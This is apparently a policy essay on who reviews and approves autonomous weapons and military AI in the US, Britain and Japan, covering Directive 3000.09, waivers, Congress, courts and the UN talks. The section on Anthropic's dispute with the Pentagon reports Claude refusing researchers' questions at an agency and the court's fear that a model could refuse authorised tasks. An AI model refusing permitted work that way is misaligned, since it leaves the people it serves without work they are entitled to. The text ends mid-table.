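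Pollard ordered a review of the advice that ministers and senior officials had received. Civil Service World's *‘Angry is an understatement’* reports that the review judged the department's submissions accurate in calling Ajax safe to operate, though the official responsible for the programme was removed afterwards. Advice can be accurate by a department's own standard and still leave a minister badly prepared for what follows. The Defence Safety Authority similarly warns that, across the ministry, internal assurance and expressions of confidence don't reliably predict safe outcomes.

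In the opinion of one witness whose evidence the UK Parliament published, formal protections can make reviewers bolder. A parliamentary committee had won a veto over appointing and dismissing the heads of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts Britain's public finances. The witness said the veto had helped the heads speak truth to power, though perhaps not at first. The delay is plausible, because people may need to see a protection work before they rely on it. But one person's view of one office isn't strong evidence, and the same witness thought that a regulator should have only as much independence as its job requires.

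Gujarat's old safeguards and QinetiQ's title as independent adviser were also formal protections, but neither worked, because the reviewer's customer was still the plant or the project team. The veto on dismissals, by contrast, took some power over the forecasters away from the government they might embarrass. A useful test of a state's claim that its weapons reviewers are independent is therefore which powers over them the buyer has lost.

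Britain already combines inside and outside checks for safety. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex H* (2026) sets out three levels of checks: first by the people doing the work, then separately by those who oversee them, and finally by people wholly independent of that part of the ministry. The ministry's published account of weapons reviews describes no equivalent of the third level. Adding one needn't delay every purchase. The lawyers at Shrivenham could keep advising procurement teams from the start, while a few security-cleared lawyers and engineers elsewhere re-examined a random sample of reviews and ordered new tests where the evidence seemed weak.

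## How do defence departments review autonomous weapons now?

For some autonomous weapons, the United States adds a second check to the lawyers' review. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, requires three of the department's most senior officials to approve the weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before it reaches the troops. None of the officials has to be a lawyer. At each stage, one of the three comes from the side of the department that develops or buys weapons.

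### Which weapons need a senior review?

Under the directive, a weapon that selects and attacks its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, one by one or as a specific group. A drone that an operator sends after a particular formation of five tanks on a screen is therefore semi-autonomous. The same drone sent to search a valley for any tank of that model is autonomous, because "any tank of this model" is too general to count as a specific group.

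Semi-autonomous weapons don't need a senior review. Some autonomous weapons don't either, mostly those that defend against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to handle. The examples in the table are invented.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank its operator chose | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Gun that shoots down missiles attacking a base, while an operator supervises | No | Supervised local defence against objects |
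| Similar gun protecting an uncrewed ship on operations | No | Supervised defence of uncrewed vessels |
| Jammer that disables enemy drones by itself | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Supervised gun that fires at people approaching a base | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only objects as targets |
| Loitering munition that searches an area for tanks | Yes | Selects its own targets |
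| Program that attacks enemy networks by itself | No | The directive excludes cyber capabilities |
| Software that only recommends targets | Probably not | The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons |

The defensive exemptions are easy to justify because a crew facing 20 missiles has no time to target them one by one, and an operator can stop the gun if something goes wrong. But the objects it fires at can have people in them, and a gun that mistakes a friendly helicopter for a missile will kill the crew. Like every exempt weapon, the gun still needs testing and a legal review, but it can enter service without any of the senior officials reviewing it.

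The exclusion of cyber tools from the senior review is harder to defend. In the Air Force's Office of Special Investigations, the commander who wants a cyber tool can also reject the lawyer's opinion of it. An autonomous tool developed there would therefore skip the senior review and might not get a firm legal check either.

### Who decides that a weapon is exempt?

The service developing a weapon first decides whether it needs senior review, because the directive makes the services responsible for submitting weapons that need approval. The department's acquisition chief must ensure that the purchasing rules require a record of each finding that a weapon is exempt. A service that is unsure can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, a panel of officials from across the department, for advice. The group advises only on request, and the directive assigns nobody to check the services'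 findings, so a programme manager who wants to avoid senior scrutiny has a reason not to ask.

Whether a weapon needs a senior review depends largely on how the department intends to use it. A weapon with an autonomous mode needs one even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode, but a weapon that could act alone is exempt if nobody intends to use it that way. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with each other. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to engage each target, so users reportedly run what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

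Classifying a weapon by its use is reasonable, since a rule based on what the software could do might cover a great many modern drones. But a unit can then turn an exempt weapon into one that needs approval just by changing its own procedures. The directive makes the combatant commanders, who lead US forces in operations, responsible for preventing this. If enemy jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, a commander would have to stop using the drone or ask Washington for approval during the fighting, and would be strongly tempted to do neither.

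The definition of a specific group is also imprecise. In one of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may then search for them one at a time. If it may, a weapon that never had a senior review will be doing something very close to what those reviews are meant to examine.

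A weapon that has already passed review needs another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The list is sensible for software that keeps changing. Here too, the service is the first to judge whether a difference is substantial.

### The two approvals

If the Army wants a loitering munition that searches for tanks, it sends a request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy before formal development begins. For large programmes, formal development begins at a set milestone in the purchasing process. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review.

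The officials must first review the design and the plans to verify that commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The munition must attack only within the time and area its operator intends, and otherwise stop or request instructions. The design and planned use must account for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and the Army must have a plan for realistic tests.

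Once the Army has built and tested the munition, the officials check how it performed under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to fool it. They also check whether trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions off, whether the Army can reprogram the munition quickly if it misbehaves, and whether someone will monitor for changes in its data or surroundings that could make it fail.

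This second approval must come before fielding, which means putting a weapon, including a prototype, into operational use by any purchasing route. Staff at the Pentagon's test office fear that the services use the faster route for prototypes to avoid operational testing, but prototypes bought that way still need the senior review. Experiments and exercises don't count as fielding, so a unit could train with the munition for months before the second approval.

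| Official | Before development | Before fielding | Part in buying weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Policy | Approves | Approves | No direct part |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Approves | No role in approval | Oversees research, development priorities and developmental testing |
| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | No role in approval | Approves | Heads acquisition |
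| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Approves | Approves | Deputy to the Chairman, who assesses what the forces need |

All three officials must approve a weapon at each stage, so any of them can block one the acquisition chief wants, and two of the three don't run development or purchasing. This is better than having the buyer decide. But all four officials belong to a department led by the Secretary of Defense, and a secretary who badly wants a weapon can make that clear to each of them. The directive doesn't specify what happens if the three disagree. A service whose munition they refused would presumably take the matter to the Deputy Secretary or the Secretary.

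The working group does the preparation. The policy office chairs it, and the other members come from the acquisition, research, testing and AI offices, the General Counsel's office, three directorates of the Joint Staff and the office of the Chairman's legal counsel. With two sets of lawyers and the independent testers, the group has a wide range of knowledge and can warn a service about problems before the officials see the request. All members must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces. All these offices are inside the department, so no State or Justice Department official has a seat.

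### What the lawyers decide and what the officials decide

The service acquiring the munition must obtain the legal review, which covers all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. Its lawyers complete a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding, both in coordination with the department's General Counsel. The senior officials' checklist requires them to verify that the lawyers have completed this work, but they don't repeat it.

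The checklist doesn't mention the result of the legal review. Another paragraph tells the services to support only weapons that are consistent with the law, which should stop an unlawful weapon before it reaches the senior officials. But each service judges its own compliance. Requiring the officials to read the legal opinion and record any conditions the lawyers attached would be a small improvement.

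The officials' own criteria are policy and go further than the law, so a lawful munition could fail review because its controls confuse people. The main criterion is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no formal or agreed definition. It doesn't require a person to approve every attack. According to a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations, cited in Just Security, the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

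The American position is fair, since a weapon that hunts submarines in mid-ocean needs less supervision than one that hunts vehicles in a town. But its vagueness makes it harder to refuse a weapon. An official who objects to the Army's munition can't point to a rule it breaks, and has to persuade two colleagues that the level of human judgement is wrong in this case. The official can still refuse alone, but would have to defend a personal view against a service that has test results and a deadline.

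The standard for failures is equally open to interpretation. The directive requires designers to minimise failures, which it explains as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it sets no numerical limit. The officials could set a limit for each weapon at the first approval and hold the service to it at the second, though a single limit for all weapons would be impractical. Without a limit set in advance, the department can decide what is acceptable after it has seen the results.

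### Who can waive the review?

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The head of acquisition can therefore request a waiver from their own superior. The directive doesn't define urgent need, and it doesn't require the Deputy Secretary to set an end date for the waiver or consult the testers.

A waiver removes only the senior officials' check that the service has tested the weapon and had its lawyers review it. The service must still do both, because other parts of the directive require them. The check could matter most in a war, when a service in a hurry may meet the testing requirements formally but learn very little from the tests.

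There is a good argument for a waiver. If an enemy starts sending swarms that jam every radio link, a weapon that needs no link could save many lives, and the troops might not have time to wait for three officials to sign. A waiver that expired after, say, 90 days would meet that need and return the weapon to the officials for review once there was some evidence of how it behaved.

### Has any weapon gone through the review?

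As of 2019, seven years after the original directive, no weapon had needed a senior review. The United States may not have developed the kinds of weapon that need one. Or programme managers may have kept an operator in charge of choosing targets partly to stay exempt, in which case the requirement influenced weapons that never went through a senior review. Either way, the absence of reviews doesn't show whether the officials would refuse a weapon.

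Little has become public since. In July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the US military had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also knew of no direct Pentagon statement denying it. It mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, as one that could eventually produce such a weapon. A lack of reported deployments doesn't rule out approvals, because a weapon could have passed the first stage and still be in development.

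The directive doesn't ban such weapons, and the US defence department may field one once three officials approve it or the Deputy Secretary waives the review. Just Security therefore goes too far in reading the directive as evidence that the US military doesn't currently authorise them.

Section 1066 of the U.S. defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requires the department to report to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, which is section 1061 of the 2026 act, requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days of issuing it, describe the weapon or technology, give the reason and state how long the waiver should last. It also adds legal reviews to three of the items that the section 1066 reports must cover, so the committees should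 learn about the part that lawyers, as well as senior officials, play in the process.

Two details of section 1061 are well drafted. The notice must be unclassified, which makes it easier for members to discuss a waiver openly, though it may have a classified annex. The rule also applies to any successor to Directive 3000.09, so the department can't avoid it by issuing the same rules under a new number.

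Congress learns of a waiver only after the decision, when troops could already have used the weapon for four weeks. Its committees can't cancel the waiver, but they can hold hearings and cut the programme's funding. The larger gap is that a weapon the service considers exempt needs no waiver, so Congress gets no notice of it. Congress could close much of this gap by asking for the written findings of exemption, which the department's purchasing rules are already supposed to require.

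### The update ordered in June 2026

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was due by 3 September, but no public version seems to have appeared by early December, so the directive's 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

The order doesn't specify any change to the senior review, the exemptions or the waiver. It calls for the update to account for the rapid progress of AI and to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. The update must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, summarises as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. A department could justify a shorter review by citing adoption, which means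 faster deployment, or a stricter one by citing assurance, which means that systems should be reliable and controllable.

The memorandum is clearer on accountability, keeping commanders and agency heads responsible for how their organisations use AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says this places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. It adds that agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Many people would not want a company to decide which weapons a democracy may have. But a supplier that knows its model is too unreliable to choose targets has useful evidence, and the threat of losing the contract gives it a reason to keep quiet.

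Annual reviews of the rules on autonomous weapons are probably a good idea. The US Department of Defense took more than ten years to replace its 2012 directive, and AI now changes far too quickly to leave the rules alone for that long. But frequent revision also makes it easier to loosen the rules a little at a time.

The update could loosen the review requirement through its definitions. If it let an operator select "all armoured vehicles in this valley" as a specific group, many drones now classed as autonomous would become semi-autonomous and skip the senior review without a waiver or notice to Congress. Just Security recommends that the department make the definition more precise and explain where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an attack would fit. Greater precision could narrow or widen the exemption, so the definition in the new directive is worth reading before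 the paragraph on approvals.

### The AI office and its new superior

The senior officials can't inspect an algorithm themselves. Directive 3000.09 gives much of that work to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which evaluates the AI in autonomous weapons, issues guidance on testing it and advises the Secretary. The office has a seat on the working group and leads the department's work on "responsible AI", a set of principles and practices meant to keep AI lawful, reliable and under control.

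Until August 2025 the head of the AI office reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg then moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. In his memo, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), he presented the move as a way to drive AI adoption. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it could now move much more quickly. Some analysts had warned that the change might sideline the department's AI work.

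Both sides were mainly arguing about how fast the department would adopt AI, but the move also affects the review of weapons. The research chief is one of the three officials who approve an autonomous weapon before development, and may ask for a waiver. The AI office used to report to the Deputy Secretary, who decides on waivers. If its engineers now think a munition's software is unsafe and the research chief wants a waiver, they would ordinarily have to go through the research chief to reach the Deputy Secretary. The directive still lets the office advise the Secretary, but bypassing a superior takes some courage. The research and AI offices still have separate seats in the working group, though both representatives now answer to the same Under Secretary.

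One possible benefit of the move is better testing early in a project, when faults are cheap to fix. The research chief oversees developmental testing and sets its standards, and closer contact with AI specialists could improve both.

GAO's October report, *Artificial Intelligence*, examined how the US defence department puts its responsible-AI policy into practice, and found gaps in monitoring in a survey of ten projects. The department's AI office writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. Around the end of October 2026, the office had few people for this work.

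According to Military Times, GAO found that the office had filled only three of the ten posts in its Responsible AI Division as of February 2026. By April, four years after making the plan, the department had not completed 29 of the plan's 64 efforts. The division's working council, where the services and agencies discuss problems with responsible AI, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department thought more cooperation would have eased problems they had during that gap. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* gives inconsistent interpretations of the guidance as an example of the problems the council is meant to resolve.

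The council stopped meeting months before the office moved and started again in the month of the move, so the move didn't cause the gap. The office's officials blamed other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI. The move is more clearly connected to the empty posts, because officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill them while the office was restructuring after the move. The reports don't show how many posts were empty before August 2025, so the restructuring may have prolonged an existing shortage.

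Directive 3000.09 requires the senior officials to verify that an autonomous weapon's AI is consistent with the department's ethical principles and with the unfinished plan. It isn't clear which of the 29 unfinished efforts concern weapons. But if some of the missing tools are for testing or monitoring AI, the officials may have to certify that a weapon meets incomplete standards.

The policy is even weaker for AI that doesn't count as a weapon. Targeting software in this category is subject to neither the senior review nor the directive's rule on ethical principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told the US public radio network NPR that the six tenets of responsible AI come from a memo, not a department instruction. Four of the ten project officials in the survey reported that their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the tenets.

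The department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, but hadn't carried out either by 22 October. Quick action is unlikely, since Hegseth argued in a January speech at SpaceX that the risks of moving too slowly with military AI outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". The Responsible AI Division exists partly to speed up adoption by giving people reasons to trust the software, so even a secretary who cares mostly about speed has a reason to fill the seven posts, as GAO also argued.

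### Who would review the weapons of the Autonomous Warfare Command?

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous and robotic systems, telling troops at Quantico that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The command would build these systems and provide them across the armed forces, according to the Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

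Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November requires the command to begin operating on 1 October 2027. Officials are to discuss its powers to buy equipment with Congress by the end of December and send the President a choice of commander by 7 January. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, Hegseth can delegate whatever powers he already has. Owen West, who leads the project, is on leave from directing the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces.

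The published milestones don't mention legal reviews, senior reviews or testing. The Senate's defence bill would make the commander of such an organisation the main tester of autonomous systems, but Congress hasn't settled that. For now, the command would come under Directive 3000.09 like every other part of the department.

The current directive requires the service secretaries, the heads of defence agencies and one combatant commander, the head of Special Operations Command, to obtain a legal review and to submit autonomous weapons for senior approval. The other combatant commanders generally fight with weapons that the services have bought, so their duty is to use them within the rules. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities". If it receives them, its commander will buy autonomous weapons, but the current directive will not require the commander to submit them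 for review.

General department policy would still require a lawyer to review each weapon, and the pending update could fix the problem by adding the new command to the list. That would give it the same standing as Special Operations Command, but it would also let a commander whose job is to spread autonomous weapons make the first decision on whether each one is exempt. It would be safer to have the working group confirm every exemption for this command. The group already has the knowledge to do so, and it shouldn't have many decisions to make, because the command produces large numbers of a few designs.

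### Who signs in Britain and Japan?

Britain has no equivalent of the three American signatures. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's rules for dependable AI, dates from November 2024 and covers all military AI, including software that isn't a weapon. Each of the ministry's main organisations has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for whether it follows the rules. The officer is much closer to the projects than an American Under Secretary and has a better chance of hearing about a problem in time. But the officer works for the organisation that wants the AI, and would first have to persuade colleagues and superiors there to accept an objection.

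A British autonomous weapon also needs the ordinary weapons review. The lawyers who do that review are more independent of the service that wants the weapon than the AI officer is. Targeting software that the ministry doesn't treat as a weapon may need the JSP 936 check but not the weapons review.

Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for research and development on equipment that uses AI. Officials first sort projects by risk. Higher-risk projects, such as equipment whose AI helps to choose targets, go through a legal and policy review and then a technical review. The review boards are housed in the Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency, which develops and buys the equipment, so they have little organisational separation from the buyer.

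Japanese reviewers have a firmer rule to apply than American ones. The government has ruled out developing fully autonomous lethal weapons, so a board that finds a project would produce one can refuse it without debating how much human judgement is appropriate. The refusal also comes at the research stage, before the agency has spent most of the money. An American Under Secretary has a higher rank and more distance from the project, but no such rule. A Japanese project team could most easily get past the board by describing its weapon as controlled by a person, and the board would need engineers from outside the agency to check that claim.

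## Who outside the department can challenge its certificate?

Nearly all the people described so far who check a weapon work for the department that wants it. Legislatures, suppliers, courts and other governments are outside the department, but they rarely read a weapons review, and only some of them can force a defence department to act.

| Outside actor | What it usually sees | What it can compel | What it has done |
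|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Ministers' answers, reports the law requires, some classified briefings | Laws, budget cuts, hearings | Required notice of US waivers; held a British inquiry into AI weapons |
| Suppliers | Their own test data, but little about how forces use the product | Nothing, though they can refuse to sell | Anthropic refused two uses, and the Pentagon excluded it |
| Courts | What the two sides file, sometimes in secret | Orders that bind the government | Upheld Anthropic's exclusion; no known ruling on a weapons review |
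| Other states | What a government chooses to tell them | Nothing without a treaty | Agreed a non-binding text on autonomous weapons |

### Legislatures

A parliament can refuse to pay for a weapon, which is a stronger power than most reviewers have. But members can't use it over a legal problem they don't know about. The US Congress now gets notice of waivers for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's test office reports to it directly. Britain's Parliament has no comparable arrangement and depends largely on ministers' answers and its own inquiries.

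In 2023 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems. In its December report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee asked for enough information and debating time to examine the government's policy before problems arose. It accepted that some of the information would be highly sensitive, but thought Parliament already had ways to handle it and that ministers shouldn't use secrecy to avoid accountability. It also asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, which the government declined to do in its reply of February 2024.

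It is hard to ask a useful question about weapons reviews without defined terms. If a peer asks how many autonomous weapons the lawyers at Shrivenham have approved, a minister might truthfully answer "none" under one definition and "several" under another. Just Security similarly argues that members of the congressional Armed Services Committees need to know what the Pentagon means by its terms before they can oversee it.

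The British ministry issued its rules on dependable AI later in 2024, but gave the new duties to officers in its own organisations. The Lords committee couldn't press for more, because such committees dissolve once they report. In September 2026, Britain joined a United Nations consensus on how to describe a lethal autonomous weapon. The description isn't binding, but members of Parliament can now ask ministers why they would use a different one at home.

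In 2015 two bodies that advise the Dutch government, one on foreign affairs and one on international law, recommended applying the Article 36 procedure strictly to autonomous weapons, with meaningful human control as the benchmark. They also wanted the Netherlands to press states to be more open with each other about the results of their reviews. The Netherlands could have started by publishing a few of its own results, but in 2017 the Dutch commission's opinions were still restricted.

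### A supplier that refused

A company that builds an AI model usually knows more about how the model fails than any legislator does. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, supplied them to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and held that deciding what is lawful was its own responsibility.

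Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models aren't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, not that the law forbids them, and he refused to drop the restriction. Anthropic's case was therefore partly about error rates, while the Pentagon's was about authority. But a weapon whose mistakes nobody can predict may also fail the legal test of whether troops can direct it at military targets.

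The dispute became public in February 2026. On 3 March, Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department began removing Claude from its systems. Its contractors may not use Anthropic's products on department work, but the rest of the federal government still can.

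Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August a federal court in California held that one was invalid under its statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The appeals court found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The evidence included Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. For the fear to be reasonable,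 the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent.

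Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians support the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

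Other companies accepted looser terms. xAI reportedly agreed to any lawful use. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The wording OpenAI published allows the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI has also argued that running the models only in the cloud keeps them out of weapons that must work without a connection.

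OpenAI's contractual limit on autonomous weapons seems to depend largely on the department's own policy, Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require a person to approve every attack and which the department can rewrite. Anthropic could have kept its restriction even if that policy changed.

There are good reasons not to give a company that power. Nobody elected Anthropic, and its terms could change with its owners or its finances. If a model refused to cooperate during an operation, people could die, which is the danger the Pentagon described to the court. Companies also aren't reliably cautious. Just Security warns that defence contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. If a government relied on its suppliers' consciences, some firms would check it strictly and others not at all.

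Congress hasn't set a standard for how reliable a model must be before it may choose targets. The department judges what is acceptable under its own directive, so deferring to elected government here mostly means deferring to the department that buys the weapons. The democratic argument for deference would be very persuasive if legislators had seen the test results and voted on a standard.

A refusal is also a blunt way to raise a reliability problem. If Anthropic refuses, the Pentagon can use a competitor's model and still field the weapon. It would be better to leave the decision to the government, let suppliers state their limits before they sign, and make them report known failures and test results to the weapons reviewers. The reporting requirement would probably prevent more bad purchases than refusals do, because it would also apply to companies willing to sell. The September ruling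 may discourage such openness, since the majority cited Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude.

### Why courts seldom examine a weapon

Anthropic could sue because it lost business through the exclusion. Most people who object to a weapon have no such loss. American courts hear only claimants with standing, which requires a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the challenged decision caused and a ruling could put right. Nobody can predict which family a badly tested drone will hit, so no family can show in advance that its injury is imminent, and a campaign group's disapproval of a weapon doesn't count as an injury.

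Courts may decline to hear a case even when a strike has caused obvious injury. American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, and its owners sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that their claims could not be heard, because judging the decision to attack would have meant answering a political question. That case concerned the choice of target, and no known judgment has decided whether a weapons review was sound.

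Secrecy makes such a case harder to bring. A claimant who can't obtain the legal opinion can't say what is wrong with it, and may not know whether one exists. A judge may be able to read a classified file in private, but then the claimant's lawyers can't point out what is missing from it.

Courts also defer to officials' judgement on security, within wide limits. Steptoe explains that the judges in Anthropic's case asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favour because national security was at stake. A court that treated a weapons review the same way would ask whether a lawyer could reasonably have approved the missile, not whether the missile is lawful. The Californian ruling suggests that courts defer less when officials punish someone for speaking, so a company or reviewer who suffers retaliation may have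 a better case than a civilian who fears the weapon.

Dutch courts have gone further in a related field, arms exports. Three organisations sued to stop the Netherlands exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel. In February 2024 an appeal court in The Hague ordered a halt, finding a clear risk that Israel would use the jets in serious violations of the law of war. In October 2025 the Supreme Court required the government to reassess the export licence, but left the assessment to the minister.

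Campaign groups can evidently get a court hearing where the rules on standing are generous. But this case rested on an export rule with a published test and on extensive public evidence about the war in Gaza. Someone challenging a new weapon before its first use would have no combat record to cite and, in most countries, no access to the review.

### What 128 states agreed

A treaty could hold every state's reviewers to a common standard. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and their group of experts agreed a non-binding text on the night of 4 September 2026. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia favour national guidelines over binding international rules.

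GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, recommended that states review autonomous weapons and review them again after any change that significantly affects how they find and attack targets. It encouraged states to exchange "relevant practices" voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. It didn't propose that reviewers be independent or that states share their reviews' findings.

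In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots objected that the draft only recommended what Article 36 already requires, and that the word "significant" would excuse too many modifications. The group also warned that even realistic simulations couldn't reliably test the more complex systems.

By the last day, the paragraph on legal reviews used "must". This changed less than it seems to, because Türkiye, which isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, put its own reading on the record before the adoption. According to a transcript published by the United Nations, Türkiye understood "must" to mean only that each state would conduct reviews under its existing obligations. It added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

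No published account of the final text mentions a requirement for independent reviewers or shared results, and the talks left little room for either. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, telling delegates that he had reduced another paragraph to its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". A rule on who may appoint a country's weapons reviewers would interfere in such matters much more than that paragraph would.

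Late changes to the text negotiated at the UN talks on autonomous weapons could make reviewers' work harder. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text, which lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A reviewer can still ask why a program chose a bus as a target, or whether anyone can reconstruct the choice afterwards, but has no agreed international text to cite if the programme office replies that it can't say.

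The text's definition may be its most useful part for weapons reviewers. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without an operator intervening. In den Bosch recorded that a system's capability matters, not what its designers intended. The definition therefore seems to include a drone that escapes the American senior review only because its users have a person approve each target.

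In den Bosch's explanation of a "specific group of targets" is closer to the current American one. It includes a particular formation but not a whole class of objects. If the pending update of Directive 3000.09 broadened the phrase to cover every armoured vehicle in a valley, other governments could cite what the chair recorded in Geneva.

The definition might also bring targeting software into weapons reviews. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari compares it with earlier drafts that covered only "functionally integrated" components. Those drafts would have excluded a military weather station, since a missile battery can fire without its data. Sari argues that under the looser wording, sensors and analytical software could count as parts of a weapon system just because they can supply it with data, and might then need an Article 36 review. He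 finds it unclear whether the experts intended this. A generous reading could bring a program such as Maven into state reviews that now leave it out, though taken literally the wording could overwhelm reviewers with radios and cameras.

The experts' report went to the convention's review conference in November. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate and warned against a "myriad of national approaches". Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Both statements are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention.

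On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee the month before. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) also reports that procedural disagreements kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention. States are therefore a long way from inspecting each other's weapons reviews.

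Governments compare their methods of reviewing weapons. Australia has convened three expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons since 2023, and at the latest, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts described their national practices. Allies that buy the same drone could also exchange test results and error rates under their existing secrecy agreements, without a treaty. A reviewer who learned that an ally's trials had gone much worse than their own country's would have a reason to reopen the review.

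### A body that could read the file

A state that wants an outside check on military AI will have to set one up itself, and secrecy needn't prevent it. Britain already lets people outside the ministries examine some of its most secret decisions. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's decision to issue a warrant to intercept communications normally needs approval from a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge. The table shows how a state could adapt the Act's rules to autonomous weapons and AI targeting software.

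| Rule | Interception warrants in Britain | A version for military AI |
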